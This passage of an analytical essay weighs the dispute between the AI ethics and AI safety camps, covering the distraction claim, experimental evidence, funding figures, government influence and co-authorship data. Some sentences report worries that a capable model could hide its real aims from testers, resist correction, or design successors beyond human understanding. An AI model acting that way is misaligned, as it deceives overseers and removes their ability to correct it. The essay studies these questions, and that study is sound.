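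The conclusion is somewhat too strong. Evaluators can test an open-ended system for particular dangers, as OpenAI set out to do for persuasion in the monitoring programme it published in December 2023. They can also test each application separately, as regulators already do with products that contain general-purpose computers. But passing these tests doesn't show that a system is safe for uses nobody thought to test, so Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify it as safe in general. Their remedy is to build "well-scoped" systems instead.

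AI safety researchers make nearly the same complaint. Häggström worries that a capable model could hide its real aims from its testers, and he quotes Scott Alexander's remark from December 2022 that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Gebru and Torres blame the lack of a defined purpose, whereas Häggström fears that the system may acquire purposes of its own. Both camps could still support the same rule, such as one that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

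Gebru and Torres list other problems with aiming for generality, including energy use and datasets too large for anyone to check. They also give the example of Lesan AI, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages and was harmed by a false claim of general ability. Its chief technology officer reported that investors left because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models were poor at those languages.

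Their last charge is that the word "safety" protects companies. Firms that present AGI as a safety problem can describe themselves as guardians of humanity while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability", in the words Jaiswal quotes. This charge concerns corporate conduct, and other critics have built their whole case on it.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

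Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" in 2023. The institute studies the power of technology companies. When the pause letter appeared, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, said the signatories had overlooked the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft, job losses among creative workers, and exaggerated claims for products. In remarks reposted by the institute, she said that attention to hypothetical risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

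In its later analysis of what it calls AGI mythology, the AI Now Institute adds that some of the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have helped speed up the industry. It also cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a company that promises AGI soon is also promising investors large profits. Mitchell made a related point about the pause letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter advanced a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Musk, one of those supporters, started his own AI company three months after signing the letter.

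These arguments explain opponents' views by their interests, as Byrnes did with AI ethicists. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team, extended the explanation from money to social position. She told Rolling Stone India that people who fear AI doom are mostly wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems. She may be right about who worries about what, but that doesn't show whether the fear of AI doom is mistaken.

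Outsiders can check AI Now's version, unlike a theory of private motives, against what companies lobbied for and released. But it describes only part of the AI safety camp. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, which would not help the industry. Other campaigners have marched to stop AI. One marcher, the writer Robin Sloan, made an argument close to AI Now's own. He doubted the direst predictions but thought a pause would prove that people can still choose. If they can't, he argued, "a machine god has already taken over this planet" in the form of the market.

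Staff inside the companies are harder to place. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several rival AI companies jointly asked Washington in July 2026 to support international work on tools to "pace" AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand them. They did not ask their employers to slow down now, and an advocate who had spoken to many of them said "they don't want a pause". A critic can reasonably object that the signatories give up little by making such a statement while the work continues. But they were still asking for the means to restrain their own employers. Sloan quotes a similar commitment from a developer that expects to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. Until someone builds a way to verify that rivals have done so, the developer gives up nothing by making that promise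 either, so whether governments and companies pay for verification is a better test of sincerity than the wording.

### Which objections need AI to be a fantasy

Several of these critics wrote as if very capable AI were imaginary. The Stochastic Parrots authors put "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks. Bender told Popular Science (*There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*) that nobody had built a digital mind or was building one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies that exists now or will soon.

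Three claims are easy to confuse here. One is that machines will not soon match people at demanding intellectual work. That was a defensible prediction in early 2023 but is a poor one at the end of 2026. Häggström had singled out AI research as the ability to watch, since a machine that can do it can speed up its own improvement. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. The employees who worried about successor systems in Fortune were extrapolating from work already under way.

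Bender also claims that there is no mind behind the output. Progress in mathematics or programming can't refute this, and she may be right. But the case for existential risk requires a system that pursues an objective effectively and resists correction, whether or not it feels or understands anything. Her objection to the word "AI" also still holds, because the word covers both credit-scoring formulas and chatbots, which have little in common. The objection is harder to sustain for a single model that does many kinds of work.

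The remaining claim is that such systems will not turn against human interests, or that people will be able to stop them if they do. Capability alone doesn't decide this, because a very able system might be obedient, and Häggström says the argument for dangerous goals is "not literally proven". A critic can therefore acknowledge everything AI can do in 2026 and still think extinction unlikely, but needs to argue for that view and can no longer rely on ridicule.

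If the danger from superhuman machines is real, it most weakens Whittaker's dismissal of it as a ghost story and the part of the Stochastic Parrots statement that treats catastrophe as a fantasy. Attention to a real danger is not a distraction, even if other causes lose out. The complaints about data labellers, stolen work and concentrated power never depended on whether that danger is real. Bender wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), that the harms "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the pause letter, took existential threats seriously without assuming superhuman machines. She told Reuters that AI could worsen dangers such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

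The objections to eugenics and to longtermist ethics also rest on other grounds. The engineering objection has become stronger. A system without a defined purpose was already hard to test when it mostly produced bad summaries of papers, and it is harder to test now that it can carry out long tasks by itself. AI Now's warning about concentrated power has also become stronger, because control of a few companies' models matters more when the models can do more. The critics' best arguments no longer depend on the premise that AI safety researchers found most insulting.

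## What the evidence shows about attention, money, influence and collaboration

The distraction claim makes a prediction that researchers can check: people who hear more about extinction should worry less about bias or job losses.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest test of this prediction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments from February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable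 AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in June. Participants considered present harms much more likely than catastrophe.

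One result, however, fit the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction for the large number of tests. But in the June experiment, which had 4,800 participants and was partly a replication, the rating rose by an insignificant 0.11 points.

Ratings are also a lenient test of whether risks compete for attention, because a person can give every danger a nine out of ten. Newspaper editors have limited space on the front page and must choose between stories. The earlier experiments included a ranking task, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published conclusion on the ratings. Hoes worded the result carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that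 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The paper prompted Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter a distraction in 2023, to concede that he "was wrong about the distraction argument", according to the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the argument fails both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that influence policy, which have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate.

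A student on an AI safety course ran a much smaller survey of 82 people. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias (a modest correlation of 0.28). People who answered questions about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against bias, but asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for AI safety. With so few respondents and several comparisons, the effect of asking about safety first could easily be due to chance.

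In 2023 an AI governance researcher, who describes himself as closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, used Google search data rather than surveys to test whether existential risk distracts from other concerns. He estimated how interest in 14 topics, people and organisations changed when interest in existential risk rose, and couldn't distinguish most of the effects from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in copyright fell by about the same amount. He named copyright as the only possible case of distraction, although most searches about copyright have little to do with AI. But his table also shows that interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 standard deviations, with an error range that excludes zero.

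In his model, general interest in AI is the only thing that drives interest in both existential risk and the other topics. He concedes that this is unrealistic. He also found that Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time existential risk became news. All three were publicly criticising the new alarm about extinction, so the quarrel may have brought them followers.

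None of this evidence covers editors, legislators or donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes the same point about Hoes and Gilardi's work. It also cites an argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that argument, researchers would have to follow particular newsrooms or committees and record which topics they dropped when extinction came up.

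The distraction claim also requires showing that talk of extinction had the effects attributed to it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment and media interest. But it accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms. Max Tegmark's remark that other issues "cease to even matter" comes close to this description. Hoes and Gilardi did not test messages of that kind in a separate group.

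Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want strict control of AI have a practical reason to talk about the present harms that AI ethics focuses on.

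### Who pays for each camp

AI safety has far more money than AI ethics. The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of the sums below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often estimates. The last row comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

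| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million expected | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety only | none | $250 million expected | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million expected | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
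| Humanity AI, ten foundations | $500 million pledged over five years | about $100 million, if spread evenly | MacArthur Foundation |

The bulletin's estimates of AI safety funding in 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion when smaller funders are included, with some double counting. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a single gift to the Future of Life Institute of tokens worth more than $600 million at the time.

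AI ethics depends more than AI safety does on long-established American foundations. The governance researcher who studied search data also examined these foundations' grants and found no sign that they fell in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League received $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. In November, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how quickly they would spend it.

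Humanity AI followed in 2025, with Ford and MacArthur among its members. Its five areas are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, so much of its money will go to work that few people would call AI ethics. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the first awards from the shared fund were $8 million for 12 organisations, with $10 million more reserved for an open call. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Grants* (2026) offers that money to community-led projects on education, labour and culture. Members also make their own grants, and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security.

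In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc says Humanity AI's $500 million is about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety each year. That compares a five-year pledge with one year of spending, and it uses a low figure for Open Philanthropy. Spread evenly over five years, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, which is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 and at most a tenth of what it expects to commit in 2026.

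But a gap in funding doesn't show that one camp took the other's money, because the largest donors mostly aren't choosing between them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its causes, which include malaria, farm animals and housing. A dollar withdrawn from AI safety would probably go to one of those, much as Scott Alexander argued about the donors of 2021. The foundations behind Humanity AI also support the arts and education, and they have never been major funders of research on loss of control.

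The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to funding both sides. In October 2026 its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, and according to the bulletin it is also expected to give $250 million to AI safety that year. But the nonprofits are community services, arts groups and local news organisations exploring how AI might help them, and few are likely to be researchers who criticise AI companies. Coefficient Giving has also moved some way towards present concerns. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's call, worth $10 million to $30 million, for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. This is small compared with its AI safety budget, but it could fund the kind of research AI ethicists do.

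The camps are more likely to compete for people than for money. Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. A graduate student who cares about AI's harms can write only one thesis, and the better-paid field has an advantage in attracting that student. AI safety could therefore weaken AI ethics by drawing away researchers, even if AI ethics keeps all its donors' money. Counting the researchers who changed fields would test this better than comparing budgets.

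In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc proposes that money can shape the feud without anyone being insincere, because funders reward the people whose criticisms they already find convincing. AI ethicists who say that extinction talk distracts from documented harms also give progressive foundations a reason to fund them, while AI safety researchers who complain that AI ethics is too vague to guide engineers appeal to donors who value technical rigour. A project that used AI safety's tools to study racial bias inside a language model might suit neither side's grant programmes.

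This version of the rivalry explanation is better than one that relies on hidden motives, because it explains how the quarrel could last even if everyone in it were honest. But the evidence for it is thin, since the rejected project is hypothetical and bradleclerc gives no example of a researcher who lost a grant by cooperating.

### Influence on governments

In October 2023 a *Politico* investigation, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", reported that Open Philanthropy's money was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Bristow and colleagues cite the article for several of the AI ethics camp's complaints about the AI safety camp: that it places sympathisers in influential jobs, that its advisers have conflicts of interest, and that it favours rules only large companies can afford.

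Paying for advisers buys access, but it doesn't show how governments used the advice. President Biden's executive order, the main American AI policy of that autumn, doesn't look like the work of one camp. It was signed at the end of October and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it quite comprehensive. Narayanan cites the order as an early case of the two coalitions helping each other.

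The British AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park days later, gives the critics a stronger case. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. This is somewhat reasonable, because a summit is a natural place to discuss dangers that cross borders. But the organisers still chose what world leaders would spend two days on, and they gave AI ethics the smaller share.

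In Europe, alarm about extinction may have helped laws aimed at other harms. After the pause letter, some members of the European Parliament wrote their own open letter, though they were sceptical of the pause letter's more dramatic warnings. The student who ran the survey suggests that this may have sped up the EU's AI Act, and that both camps could support many of the act's rules on transparency and accountability. A commenter replied that the two camps' policies sometimes conflict. Some AI safety advocates have wanted only a few companies to build the most advanced models, to slow the race between them, but that would concentrate power further. A government that took the risk of extinction very seriously might also restrict civil liberties in ways that AI ethicists would never accept.

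Both camps have since lost ground. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* partly blames AI ethics for the change of mood in Washington, arguing that its concerns have put officials off the word "safety" when they might otherwise listen to warnings about existential risk. This is the distraction claim in reverse, and it rests on one commentator's impression of Washington.

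By 2026 the contest had moved into elections. According to bradleclerc, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Leading the Future, a rival group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, aimed to raise $125 million to oppose it. AI ethics has allies in civil rights organisations, but bradleclerc describes no election fund of similar size on its side.

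Some AI ethicists, Gebru among them, believe that AI safety's preferred rules already serve the companies, which gives them a reason not to join AI safety against the opponents of regulation. A developer whose product passes an official test for dangerous capabilities can present it as approved while people continue to suffer harms that the test didn't cover. These critics think a victory for AI safety could make matters worse, even if AI ethics received more money or attention.

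### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* contains the most detailed measurement of how little the fields cooperate. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and mixed otherwise. They gave each author one of the same labels, based on all of that author's papers. Their author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

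Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one camp. That figure covers only ties among pure safety and pure ethics researchers, and leaves out the 51 per cent of authors in the network who were mixed. This follows from the in-group rates they also report, which are 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These rates imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between them, so 4.9 out of 5.9 ties, or 83.1 per cent, stay within one camp. The arithmetic works only if the count leaves out every tie to a mixed author.

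Not everyone in the mixed half works across the two camps, however, because a single paper that matched one keyword from each list was enough to classify its authors as mixed. Real cooperation is probably more common than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests, but less common than the 51 per cent figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting everyone else.

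When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1 per cent of authors fell to zero, as it did in their randomised networks. *Closing the Gap* repeats an overstated version of this result, in which connections between the camps fall to zero once the top 1 per cent are removed.

Their measure of distance is more convincing, and it shows a real but moderate divide. Of all pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random.

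Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the fields share many themes. Co-authorship can't establish this, because a specialist in the inner workings of neural networks and a scholar of discrimination law might rarely write together even if they admired each other's work.

Other scholars have long considered the division a mistake. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns about AI are connected and that researchers should pay more attention to the connections. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions, including how advanced a system is, how soon its effects will appear, and how certain or extreme they are. Someone can worry about an extreme but imminent danger, or about a mild one that lasts for centuries.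 In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk likewise asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the links between them.

Bristow and her co-authors make the fullest case, pointing to much agreement between the camps as well as many disagreements that cut across them. Both sides want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals and think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously. Both also fear that today's design mistakes will be hard to undo. The camps don't divide neatly by party politics either, since each side of the argument about uncontrollable AI includes people on the left and the right.

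They also argue that the stereotype is dangerous in itself. Research on conflict suggests that when people's opinions sort into two opposing blocs, each side can more easily caricature the other, and fewer people are left who can explain one side to the other. This can damage the response to a shared problem, as it did with climate change and Covid-19. If journalists and researchers keep describing two hostile camps, newcomers may feel obliged to join one.

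Bristow and her colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to separate the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. A critic can reject the conception that Gebru and Torres attack and still want AI to be safe. Bristow and her colleagues also recommend institutions with separate teams for different risks, joint projects, and more tests of disputed claims. People on each side should say publicly when they agree with the other, because a concession from an opponent, such as Narayanan's admission about distraction, is unusually persuasive.

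They acknowledge that some people reject bridge-building altogether, and believe these people are a minority, but give no count. Others in AI ethics would cooperate if AI safety advocates admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real, and admitting this would do AI safety little harm.

The argument shows that the camps are poor descriptions of what people believe, but two groups can distrust each other even when their own members disagree. The authors were worried enough about that distrust to withhold some of their references and to thank no one by name for commenting on their drafts.
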